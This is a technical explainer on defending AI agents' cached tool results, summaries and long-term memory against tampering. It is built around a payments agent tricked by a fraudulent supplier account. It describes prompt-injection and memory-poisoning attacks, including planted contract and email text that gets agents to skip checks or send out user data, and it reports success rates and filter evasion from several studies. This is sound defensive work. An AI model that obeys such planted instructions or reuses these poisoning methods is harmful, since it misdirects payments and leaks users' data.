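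The draft lists acceptable sources for public keys, including a key file on a website the verifier can authenticate and a key an administrator has added to the verifier's configuration. With only one directory company, the payments company can get the public key when it signs the contract and install it in the runtime and the auditor's software. It should install the auditor's copy itself rather than leave that to the contractor.

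As with tags, the stored data shouldn't determine the algorithm. Farley tells verifiers to use the algorithm declared in the receipt, but the signature doesn't cover that declaration. The verifier should therefore accept the directory's key only for Ed25519.

Each key should be valid only for the results its owner has authority over. Otherwise the company that provides the agent's weather tool could sign a false supplier record, and the runtime would accept it because the key is on its list of trusted keys. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) applies this principle to the identity of MCP servers. A server publishes a signed document stating how sensitive the data it handles may be. The agent's side checks the document against a fixed list of trusted keys, each with an optional expiry date and the sensitivity levels that its holder may approve. The program can lock the list after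 startup to prevent anyone from adding keys.

In Metere's tests, the design rejected all 14,378 distinct forged documents that a language model wrote. This is weak evidence, since the model had no trusted private key and couldn't have made a valid signature. The tests also exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a genuine document came from the server it described. The signed document can now list the addresses at which it is valid. The design covers only the server's identity, and Metere leaves revocation of individual documents to future work.

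If someone steals the directory's private key, the directory has to notify every verifier that the key is revoked. Rajagopalan and Rao use a central registry in which an administrator can revoke a key immediately, and they give each session temporary keys that expire on their own. Figuera's design uses a signed list of keys that verifiers may keep for up to 24 hours, so a verifier with an old copy could accept a stolen key for most of a day after it was revoked. The payments runtime should fetch the list much more often than once a day, because a forged supplier record can redirect a payment within minutes.

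The runtime and the auditor need different rules for old signatures. When the directory revokes a key, the runtime should discard every cached result signed with it and request the records again. An auditor can't discard last year's receipts, most of which the directory signed before the theft. But a thief can write any date into a forged receipt, so Figuera checks when a public log accepted each receipt and rejects any accepted at or after the revocation time. Forgeries the thief published between the theft and the revocation still pass.

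### Sello and receipts from the tool's side

Figuera's protocol, Sello, puts the private key with the service that receives the agent's call. It separates three parties whose interests may conflict: the owner of the agent, the operator who runs it and the service it calls. In the supplier example these are the payments company, the contractor and the directory. One call would work like this:

1. The payments company receives an authorization token for its agent. The token contains the company's public encryption key, and the token's issuer signs it so that the contractor can't substitute another key.
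2. The contractor's runtime presents the token to the directory and calls `get_supplier(id=4417)`.
3. The directory checks the token, looks up the record ending in 0193 and creates a receipt. The receipt contains a hash of the request, a hash of the record, the outcome and the time.
4. The directory encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own Ed25519 key.
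5. The directory returns the record to the runtime and sends the receipt to a transparency log, a public record that anyone can check for later changes.
6. The payments company computes a hash of the token, searches the log for it, verifies the directory's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The contractor can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the directory's private key. Only the payments company can read the receipts, but outsiders can still see which service signed each one and which ones belong to the same token, so they could count the agent's calls to the directory.

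The complete signed receipt, without the log's proof, takes 467 bytes whatever the size of the record. Figuera measured the processing time on an Apple M2 laptop over ten runs of 1,000 receipts:

| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Service creates a receipt | 0.45 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Owner checks a receipt | 0.28 ms | 1.03 ms |

At that rate, a service that answers 1,000 calls a second would use about 45% of one processor core to create receipts. An owner could check a batch of 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the results exclude the time needed to reach a real log. A service can avoid that delay by answering the agent first and publishing the receipt afterwards.

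Figuera acknowledges, among other gaps, that there is no receipt if the agent doesn't call a service, so the owner can't tell an idle agent from one that is acting through services outside the scheme. Figuera suggests that selected services could send the owner regular messages whose absence would raise an alarm, but has not built this.

A cache causes the same gap even when no one is dishonest, because the directory issues no receipt when the runtime answers a call from the cache. The payments company sees one receipt and two payments, and must rely on the contractor's log to learn what the agent read before the second payment.

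Sello also fails if the service and the operator collude. For example, a directory employee could sign a receipt for a false record in return for a share of the stolen money. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services that took part in the same action. This would help if an independent bank had also confirmed the account, but many tool calls involve only one service.

The largest practical problem is that services have no reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make them a condition of settlement, or customers could pay more for services that issue them. The payments company can more simply ask for signed results in its contract with a directory it already pays, but it has no such influence over a free public website.

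### Comparing the receipt before using the result

Publishing a receipt does not prevent changes to the cached copy. If the contractor's employee changes the record to 7720 at 10:05, the directory's receipt still contains the hash of the genuine record. The runtime will detect the change at 10:20 only if it hashes the cached record and compares the result with the hash in the receipt before the model reads the record. Without that comparison, the agent pays the wrong account, and the payments company discovers the mismatch only if it checks later.

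In Sello, the runtime can't make this comparison. The directory encrypts the hash so that only the agent's owner can read it, and the design deliberately keeps the owner's private key from the operator. With that key, the runtime could read the receipts, but the contractor could also read every other receipt encrypted to the company.

The directory can solve this by signing the result twice. It publishes the encrypted receipt for the payments company and also returns a readable signature with the record. The runtime stores that signature in the cache and checks it on every read. This stops an outsider, or an employee who can access the cache but not the runtime. An employee who can change the runtime could still skip the check, but the published receipt helps the payments company prove what the directory returned.

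### Attested hardware and TEE.fail

Attested hardware offers some protection when the tool's owner refuses to sign results. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read or change. The processor signs a statement identifying the program inside, and outsiders can check the signature with the manufacturer's public keys. If the contractor ran its gateway this way, its administrators could not secretly replace the program with one that altered results.

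*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway built on this idea. The gateway checks each tool call against a written policy. The hardware's statement includes a hash of that policy, so an auditor can confirm which rules the gateway applied. The signed record lists the tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call. cMCP produces one record per session by default, but a developer can configure it to produce one per call.

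The record doesn't yet cover the tool server's response. An auditor could use it to confirm that the gateway allowed `get_supplier`, but not that the directory returned 0193. Siddique plans to extend the system, which is still a developer preview, to the tool server. The system can also run in a software mode without special hardware, but an auditor should reject records from that mode because they depend on the operator's honesty as much as an ordinary gateway's signature does.

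Even a gateway that signed the whole response would need to check its cache. The hardware protects the program's memory, but Redis entries are stored outside that memory. The program would have to keep its tagging or signing key in the protected memory and verify each entry it reads back.

The hardware can also fail. Siddique reports that in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted the keys used to sign these statements from fully patched systems with AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, two widely used forms of the technology. They used a device costing less than $1,000 that connects to the machine's DDR5 memory. Someone with such a key could sign a statement that an approved program was running when it wasn't.

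TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so its importance depends on where the contractor runs the gateway. A contractor with its own servers could attach the device itself, while one that rents a server from a large cloud provider would need help from someone in the provider's data center. For the payments company, attested hardware is a reasonable defense against the contractor's remote administrators, but a weak one against a contractor that owns the machine.

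### What the standards cover

No accepted MCP standard specifies how a tool's server should sign its results. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) notes that MCP relies on the encryption of the connection and can't check the integrity of messages itself. It recommends adding signatures and suggests putting them directly into the JSON of sensitive messages, together with expiry times and data that prevents replay. It also recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It does not specify who should hold the signing key.

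A developer who follows this advice will still need separate protection for the cache. A message signature that expires after a minute helps against someone who records and resends the message, but a supplier record stays in the cache for an hour. If the runtime stored the signed message, the signature would have expired by the second invoice. The directory should therefore sign the record separately from the message, with a lifetime that suits the data.

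The MCP proposal SEP-2787 would add signed records of tool calls. A proposed version by vaaraio (2026), *feat(attestation): add SEP-2787 reference implementation (proposed shape)*, covers only the request. The signature covers the tool's name, the stated purpose of the call, the issuer, the time limits and a hash or other representation of the arguments. The first draft had an optional acknowledgement field that went beyond the request, but vaaraio removed it and left records of results to a later extension. The proposal also permits HMAC records, which outsiders can't check without the secret key.

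SEP-2787 is not on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, whose latest entry dates from October 2026. Under the protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant and its pull request is closed, though a new sponsor can revive it. Developers were already discussing SEP-2787 in May, so by December it would be dormant unless it had found a sponsor.

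Farley's draft, known as acta, mainly covers access decisions. A proxy between the agent and its tools signs a receipt recording whether a policy allowed or refused a call. The draft warns that an "allow" receipt doesn't show that the tool ran, and calls for a separate receipt after the call to record the outcome. Every receipt has an optional field for a hash of the tool's output, so an operator could use the format to sign results. A receipt can also contain the first 256 characters of the output, which for a supplier record could include the bank account number, although the draft elsewhere forbids sensitive parameters in receipts.

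The draft lets a receipt carry evidence signed by a second party, and that evidence can include a hash. For instance, the contractor's proxy could sign the decision to allow a payment and attach the directory's signed statement about the supplier record. Farley requires verifiers to confirm that the second key is outside the first signer's control, because otherwise a proxy could sign its own evidence and present it as independent. The directory's signature doesn't cover the decision, so the contractor could reuse the same statement for another payment. The verifier therefore has to check that the record and its date fit the payment.

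Acta is Farley's individual submission to the IETF, the body that publishes many internet standards. The IETF's page for an earlier version, from June, lists no publication stream and no intended status as an RFC, the IETF's form of published specification. The third revision, from August, is labeled informational and expires on March 2, 2027. Its list of corrections shows why a developer should be careful about adopting it early. One reviewer built an independent verifier and found that sections of the previous version were inconsistent about which bytes the signature covers, so two programs that followed different sections would have rejected each other's genuine receipts.

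Two other drafts come closer to covering results or messages. *XAIP Receipts* (2026) identifies the inputs and outputs of a call and lets the caller add a second signature to the same record. The draft cautions that two valid signatures don't prove that the tool worked correctly or that the signers didn't collude. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed envelopes around individual MCP messages, with replay protection.

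The payments company doesn't have to wait for any of these drafts. It can agree with the directory on a format that covers the tool name, the arguments, the exact bytes of the record and the times, and both sides can use an existing Ed25519 library. The agreement should also specify how the directory will announce a new public key and how quickly it will report a stolen private key.

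## Protecting summaries and other data derived from tool results

The directory can sign a supplier record because the record is short and the agent uses it exactly as it arrives. Longer results often reach the agent only as summaries. Suppose the payments agent can also call `read_contract(id=4417)`, which returns the company's 40-page contract with Harlow Fasteners. The contract is about 20,000 words long, and the agent needs only a few facts from it to process a typical invoice, such as how soon payment is due. The runtime therefore has a model write a 300-word summary and stores it in Redis for later invoices.

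Agent systems also summarize their own sessions. In compaction, a summary replaces the older turns of a long conversation, including their tool results. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for this. The conversation has to fit in the model's context window, the most text it can read at once, and answers get worse as a conversation grows. Many agents also write notes at the end of a session and read them in later ones. In all these cases, the agent relies on text that a model derived from tool results.

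### A record that ties a summary to its sources

The contract's tag covers only the contract's exact bytes, so it can't protect the summary. The runtime can give the summary its own tag, but a tag over the text alone shows only that the runtime stored that text. It doesn't show which version of the contract the model read or what else was in the model's context.

The new tag should therefore cover a fuller record:

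| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Format name and version | `summary/1` | Prevents anyone from passing off a summary as an original result |
| Tenant and subject | `payments`, supplier 4417 | Prevents anyone from moving the summary to another supplier |
| Summary | The 300 words | The text the agent will read |
| Source hashes | Hashes of the contract and the supplier record | Identify the exact versions the model read |
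| Model | Name and version | Lets the company find every summary from a model that proves unreliable |
| Prompt version | `contract-summary-6` | Does the same for a faulty prompt |
| Least trusted source | `supplier` | Limits what the agent may do with the summary |
| Creation and expiry times | March 2, June 2 | Limit how long the agent uses it |

The trust label needs a fixed order. The company might use `company` for data that only its staff can change, `supplier` for anything a supplier provides, and `public` for web pages, from most to least trusted. A summary *d* of sources *s<sub>1</sub>* to *s<sub>n</sub>* then gets the lowest label among them:

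*label(d) = min(label(s<sub>1</sub>), …, label(s<sub>n</sub>))*

The supplier record has the label `company`, but Harlow uploaded the contract through the supplier website, so the summary has the label `supplier`.

When the next invoice arrives, the runtime checks the summary's tag and fields as it would for any cached result. It also compares the stored contract hash with the hash of the contract now on file. If Harlow and the company have amended the contract, the hashes differ and the runtime makes a new summary. The runtime should hash only the contract's text, not the whole cache entry, because the entry's timestamps change every time the runtime fetches the contract.

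The list of sources has to include everything the model read while writing the summary. If the model updated an earlier summary, the new record lists the hash of that summary's record and takes its label into account. Otherwise, text could get a more trusted label by passing through a model twice.

### An altered summary and a faithful summary of a bad source

Suppose the contract requires the company to confirm any change of bank details by telephone, and the summary mentions this. If an attacker with the Redis password deletes that sentence, the tag no longer matches and the runtime summarizes the contract again.

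Now suppose a fraudster gets hold of Harlow's login for the supplier website and uploads an "amended" contract. It matches the real one except for a passage on page 31, which contains a new account number ending in 7720 and an instruction for the company's agent to skip the telephone call. The summarizing model includes both points because anyone paying an invoice would want to know about them, and the runtime then tags the summary.

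Every check passes. Nobody has changed the summary since the runtime stored it, its source hash matches the contract on file, and the company approved both the model and the prompt. The summary may make the attack more effective, because the planted passage was a few sentences among 20,000 words and now takes up much of a short text that the agent reads for every Harlow invoice. The summary may also have dropped the page number and any sign that the claim came from a supplier.

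### How often planted text survives

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often this happens in two agents with long-term memory, OpenClaw and HERMES. Their attacker can only put text in the documents, emails and web pages the agent reads, and can't write to the memory. A system that tagged its memory entries would therefore give the planted ones valid tags.

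The study identifies compaction as one of four routes into memory. Compaction prompts usually don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the model tends to keep whatever seems important. An attacker can make a claim seem important by repeating it in the same or different words. The attacker can also trigger compaction sooner by using long documents to fill the context.

The researchers built a benchmark, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks across seven kinds of task, including email, web browsing and running code. After each task, a model acting as judge looked for the attacker's instruction in the agent's memory. If it was there, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent acted on it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that worked from start to finish:

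| Attack | Agent | Stored | Acted on later, if stored | Worked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated claim, stored during compaction | OpenClaw | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% |
| Repeated claim, stored during compaction | HERMES | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact, stored because it looked relevant | OpenClaw | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| False fact, stored because it looked relevant | HERMES | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |

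Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around the model. HERMES saves information more readily and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model decides to search it. A developer can therefore reduce the risk considerably by storing less in memory and loading it only when needed.

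The exact rates may not carry over to other systems. Dash and colleagues tested only one model. For email, Slack and web browsing, they also gave the agent the planted text directly, in a block marked as untrusted, instead of having it call a tool.

They also tested four filters designed to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84.4% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks improved some of them slightly, but none became reliable.

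Summarizing removes some planted text by accident. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four earlier attacks against four memory systems, which often rewrite or shorten what they store. The attacker's meaning survived in 59.4% of cases on average. But an attacker can test wording on copies of common memory systems and choose wording that survives. Their own attack, which does this, still changed the agent's behavior in 41% to 66% of cases when they added any of eight defenses.

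### One poisoned tool result in MemoryDojo

*MemoryDojo* follows a single poisoned tool result over a longer period. The benchmark combines tasks such as banking and travel booking into 155 sequences of sessions. The researchers tested five memory systems that store information in different forms, including extracted facts, linked notes and graphs.

The table gives the results for 93 sequences in which all the tasks came from one domain, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The last two columns show how often the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session, first with ordinary planted text and then with text the researchers had tuned for each memory system:

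| Memory system | Stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it | Sequences affected | Sequences affected, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 15% | 40% |

Mem0 stored the planted text least often, perhaps because it uses a model to extract facts from each session and drops the rest. Graphiti stored it nearly every time but often failed to return it. In one banking run, Graphiti held an exact copy of the text, but its search returned only short statements about relations between things, which did not include it.

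The planted text also spread to new entries. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved it got at least some of it from entries written or changed after the original attack. With tuned text, the share rose to 63%. The benchmark leaves retrieved memories out of the record that each session writes back, so some of the text presumably returned through the agent's own actions and answers, which the record includes. A trust label therefore has to reflect everything the model read during a session. If the runtime labeled only the text it passed to the summarizer, the agent's answer could carry the fraudster's claim into memory under the label `company`.

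A memory full of harmless material weakens the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. When the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and used tasks from several domains, Letta's agent never acted on the planted text in a later session, but Memora's still did in 45% of sequences.

### Testing the remedies on page 31

Neither MemoryDojo nor Dash and colleagues tested defences built into the summarizing step. Dash and colleagues recommend several, including keeping untrusted sources separate, recording where each memory came from and filtering during compaction. The company can still work out how each defence would handle the fraudster's contract.

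**Keeping the original.** A stored hash can confirm that a copy of the contract is the right one, but it can't recreate a lost contract, so the company also has to keep the text to check the summary against it. The runtime should check individual claims, for example whether a second summary also gives 30 days for payment, or whether each statement has a supporting passage in the contract. Comparing the wording of two summaries doesn't work, because models usually choose their words partly at random and two accurate summaries of the same contract will seldom be identical. Checking claims catches a model that invents or omits something, but it doesn't catch the fraudster, because page 31 really does contain the new account number. The original mainly helps a person, who can see that the claim appears only in a recent upload.

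**Extracting fixed fields.** The runtime could ask the model for a short form instead of free text: days until payment as a whole number, early-payment discount as a percentage, and notice period in months. Ordinary code then rejects anything that doesn't fit. The form has no field for a bank account or an instruction, so neither the number ending in 7720 nor an instruction can get through. This is the strongest of the remedies for page 31, but it works only if the developer chooses the fields carefully. If the form had a yes-or-no field for telephone confirmation, the fraudster could word the contract so that the model fills in "no". The form also omits anything the developer didn't foresee, such as an unusual clause on disputed goods.

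Summarizing the contract again before a large payment captures any changes to it and avoids relying for months on one summary that happened to be wrong. But a second model, even if it works correctly, will probably report the same instruction from page 31. The runtime also has to keep the contract away from the model that proposes payments, which would otherwise read the fraudster's original wording. A separate model with no tools should read the contract instead. That model can answer a narrow question, such as when the invoice is due, and return only a date.

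The trust label can keep the agent from acting on page 31, even though it can't show that the page is false. The company could require every account number to come from data labeled `company`. Because the runtime can't determine which text influenced the model, the model should propose only the supplier number and the amount, and the runtime should look up the account itself. The payment software should also enforce the telephone rule, so that no contract can waive it.

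One drawback of trust labels is that they only go down. Once the agent has read Harlow's contract, everything it writes in that session is labelled `supplier`, even a useful note about an unrelated invoice. Raising labels automatically would defeat their purpose, but a staff member could raise one after checking the claim, or the runtime could raise it after finding the same fact in a `company` source.

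Some summaries are also unnecessary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that uses rules to clear old tool results from a conversation. *Compaction*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide for its agent-testing software, offers editing and trimming as alternatives to summarizing. If the agent later needs a cleared result, it can call the tool again. This suits short records that are easy to fetch, but the agent loses anything it would have to work out again.

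### Epistemic Guard

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) builds a strict form of trust labeling into the memory database. The software accepts an entry only if it has a valid Ed25519 signature. It has signing functions for five kinds of data, including direct statements from the user, facts the user has confirmed, and verified tool results. It also recognizes the model's own prose and untrusted text from tools or the web, but it can't sign either kind, so neither can enter the database under its own label.

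A model wrote the summary of Harlow's contract, so the software would refuse it. The company could instead have an employee check the payment terms and store them as facts confirmed by a user. This would stop the fraudster's instruction unless the employee approved it, but somebody would have to check every contract. Few companies could afford to do the same for session notes, which an agent may write hundreds of times a day.

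In Maxwell's tests, the database accepted all 200 properly signed entries and rejected all 100 unauthorized ones. Of the unauthorized entries, 50 were labeled as model prose and 50 had forged signatures. None were labeled as untrusted tool text, though the same rule should block it. A harder test would use text with the wrong label, because the design relies on the calling program to label data correctly. A program that marked the fraudster's contract as a verified tool result could get a valid signature for it.

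A web claim can also enter the database as an inference if enough independent sources support it. Epistemic Guard first merges pages that appear to be copies of each other, so three reprints of one rumor count as a single source. It recognized every set of copies when about 15% of the wording differed, 40% of sets when about 30% differed, and none when about 45% differed and the clauses had been rearranged. An attacker who rewrites a claim for each page, as in some MPBench attacks, could therefore make one source look like several.

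### Context that model providers seal

Model providers protect some derived data themselves. When a Claude model reasons before it answers, the application receives the reasoning in a "thinking block" and sends it back on the next turn. Each block includes a signature field which, according to Anthropic, holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the service can use this field to verify that Claude generated the block. An attacker who can edit a stored conversation therefore can't get the service to accept forged reasoning.

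For newer Claude models, Anthropic also checks the conversation around the block. According to *Preserved thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, a block is tied to the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these changes, the service either returns an error or drops the block and continues, depending on the developer's setting. Anthropic's support article of the same name says the aim is to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

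The check can nevertheless expose some tampering with tool results. Suppose the runtime saves a checkpoint after the model has read Harlow's record and reasoned about it, and an attacker changes 0193 to 7720 in the saved record. When the session resumes, the thinking block no longer matches the messages before it, and the request fails. But the payments company shouldn't rely on this, for three reasons:

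- If the developer has chosen to drop mismatched blocks, the request goes through with the false number.
- An attacker who can edit the checkpoint can delete the later thinking blocks, which leaves nothing to compare.
- If the record was already false when the model first read it, the block is tied to the false version and the check passes.

Thinking blocks are also derived data, and they can remain after the text that influenced them is deleted. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove every thinking block after the point where the text first appeared. If the company deleted page 31 from a session but left the later thinking blocks, the model could still use reasoning based on that page.

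Providers seal other content too. Anthropic's web search tool, introduced in 2025, returned page text in an encrypted field for the application to send back on later turns. OpenAI's compaction feature returns an encrypted item that carries the important state and reasoning from the earlier conversation. The application passes this item back unchanged, and OpenAI doesn't intend it to be human-readable. According to older OpenAI documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction keeps the user's messages word for word and puts tool calls and their results into the encrypted item.

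Encryption keeps a database thief from reading the compacted history, but it also keeps the company's filters and employees from finding the fraudster's instruction if it got into the item. Encryption alone also doesn't show that an item is the latest one for a particular session, so the runtime should store it with its own tag, session number and trust label. For the contract, the company is better off with a summary it can read. Anthropic's compaction lets developers replace the standard summarizing prompt, so they could ask for the source of every fact. The model may not always comply, so the runtime still needs to set the trust label itself.

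### Influence that remains after the text is gone

Some systems store the model's internal state as well as text. As a model reads, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which have nothing to do with cryptographic keys. A key-value cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The numbers for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If *R<sub>1</sub>* is an earlier passage and *R<sub>2</sub>* a later one, the stored state for *R<sub>2</sub>* differs according to whether the model read *R<sub>1</sub>* first:

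*C(R<sub>2</sub> | R<sub>1</sub>) ≠ C(R<sub>2</sub>)*

This is not a problem in ordinary prompt caching, which requires identical earlier text. Some newer designs keep the state for a useful passage, discard what came before it and insert the state into other conversations. Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) showed in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* that an attacker can exploit this. The discarded passage contains misleading reasoning, and the retained passage contains the attacker's answer without that reasoning. When a later user's model receives the stored state, it tends to give the attacker's answer.

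Zhu and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions and programming tasks. When the later question was the same as the attacker's, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases. When the system had to find the stored state by searching for similar material, the rate was 16% to 46%. The science results somewhat overstate the effect, because the models sometimes chose the attacker's answer without any poisoned state. The researchers also built the searchable store themselves, although they showed separately that an attacker could produce suitable passages through an ordinary chat interface.

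In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the visible text the same but computed the state for *R<sub>2</sub>* twice, once after *R<sub>1</sub>* and once alone. The attack succeeded more often with the state computed after *R<sub>1</sub>* for every model and dataset. A text filter that read only *R<sub>2</sub>* flagged 1% of the poisoned entries. The researchers tried just one filter, but any filter that reads only the retained text would miss the misleading reasoning in *R<sub>1</sub>*.

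A tag over the retained text therefore doesn't protect such a system, and a tag over the stored numbers detects only changes made after the system saved them. The record for each entry must include the hashes and trust labels of everything the model had read by then, including passages the system has since discarded. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting all of that text before storing the state, which adds some overhead. Alternatively, the system could store only the text of *R<sub>2</sub>* and have the model process it again in each new conversation. This removes the hidden influence of *R<sub>1</sub>* but loses the time the cache was meant to save, and the attacker's answer is still in the text.

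## When a correctly signed result is itself malicious

A valid tag or signature shows only that someone with the right key created it for these exact bytes, not that the source was honest, that the content is true or that an agent can safely follow it. If an attacker gets false data into a result before it is tagged or signed, the result will pass every check on the cache.

### A fraudulent note in a genuine record

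Suppose the supplier website has a box for billing notes, which the supplier database copies into the notes field of the supplier's record. At 9:55 the fraudster who has Harlow's login enters a note saying Harlow now uses the account ending in 7720. At 10:00 the agent calls `get_supplier(id=4417)`, and the database returns a record with the genuine number, 0193, in the account field and the fraudster's claim in the notes. The runtime tags this record and caches it for an hour. When the agent needs it again at 10:20, the tag is valid, the argument hash matches and the version counter is current.

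While the note remains in the database, a fresh call would return it too, so the cache adds little risk until the source changes. If the staff delete the note at 10:10, the agent can keep reading the cached copy for another 50 minutes unless their software also raises the version counter. A shared cache can also expose more sessions to text that appears only briefly. A web page that shows planted text for one minute would normally affect only the sessions that fetch it in that minute, but the cache can serve that text for an hour to every session that makes the same request.

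The record previously had the trust label `company`, but suppliers can now write part of it through the notes field. Labeling the whole record `supplier` would stop the agent from using the account number, so the runtime should label each field separately and include the labels in the tagged data.

### A tool that signs false results

Sometimes the tool itself is malicious. In *MalTool*, the attacker publishes a tool on a public site where developers look for agent tools, then waits for someone to install it. The attacker doesn't know which agent will use the tool or for what. The study covers 13 harmful behaviors, including stealing files, deleting data and inserting false records into an agent's memory. The researchers had language models write the tools and ran each one to confirm it worked. Models with their normal safety training still produced working examples of all 13 behaviors. With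 the commercial models, each tool cost one to three cents on average.

The researchers then hid this code in 5,727 real tools and tested six scanners on them. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, missed at least 98% of the altered tools for every behavior. A combined test, which flagged a tool if any of the six scanners did, missed at most 21.5% for any behavior. But it also flagged about two-thirds of 1,147 code repositories containing ordinary tools. Two of the researchers examined 200 of the flagged tools and found nothing malicious, so most of these flags were probably false alarms.

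None of the 13 behaviors is simply returning a false answer. That would probably be harder for scanners to detect, because a tool that returns 7720 instead of 0193 doesn't have to open a password file or contact a strange server. If the tool runs on its owner's server, the company can't scan its code at all.

A dishonest tool can put a valid signature on false results. The signature still identifies the tool that supplied them, so the company running the agent can revoke that tool's key after discovering the fraud. Running outside tools in separate processes, without access to the agent's files, limits the damage they can do before then.

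### Text that an outsider plants

An uncompromised tool can also return malicious text. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sends a single email to the user of an AI email assistant. The attacker can't write directly to the assistant's memory or change its tools. When the assistant reads the email, text from it enters long-term memory and has no visible effect for many sessions. When the user then discusses a sensitive subject such as taxes, the planted text leads the assistant to email the user's information to the attacker.

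The researchers built a simulated assistant with four kinds of memory: a list the agent edits, the fact-extracting system Mem0, a searchable store of past conversations, and the recent conversation history. They automatically tuned the planted email for each setting, then tested it on 20 new cases with 100 harmless sessions in between. The attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15% to 85% with GPT-5-mini. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. The order of the harmless sessions also affected the results considerably, so small differences between settings mean little.

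The table shows how four defences performed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges cover the kinds of memory each defence applies to, and the last column is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Store nothing from a session that read email | 0–5% | 54–71% |
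| Limit each stored item to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Block sending after the agent reads untrusted content | 0% | 51–71% |

The last defence is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent can do with it:

1. Each session starts out untainted.
2. The session becomes tainted when the agent reads email or retrieves a memory marked as tainted.
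3. The runtime puts the same mark on anything it saves from a tainted session.
4. Before running a tool that sends email, the runtime checks the session and blocks the call if the session is tainted.

The attacker can't get around this rule with better wording, because ordinary code enforces it. The result cache must also keep the mark. If the runtime dropped it when storing Harlow's record, the fraudster's note would taint the 10:00 session but not the 10:20 session that read the cached copy.

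The rule also prevents the assistant from reading an email and replying to it without the user's help. The payments company couldn't use the rule in this form, because every payment starts with an invoice from outside, but the company could still require account numbers to come from fields labeled `company`.

### How well models resist injected instructions

Developers also try to make the model treat tool results as data. They put results in messages marked as tool output and tell the model not to follow instructions in them, and model companies train their models to distinguish this data from instructions. The runtime should put cached results in the same kind of message as fresh ones. Piet and colleagues warn that systems often insert memories into the system prompt, which models learn to give more weight than tool output.

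Published tests show considerable progress since late 2025, especially for Anthropic's models. The earliest figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports a test by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports the results for Opus 4.6, and a later article by The Decoder covers Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6 Sol. An injection is "indirect" when the instruction arrives in outside content such as a tool result.

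| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
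| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |

These tests differ too much to support a ranking, and even the results for Opus 4.6 alone depend heavily on the setting. In the graphical interface, added safeguards reduced its attack success rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1%. Newer models have continued to improve. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

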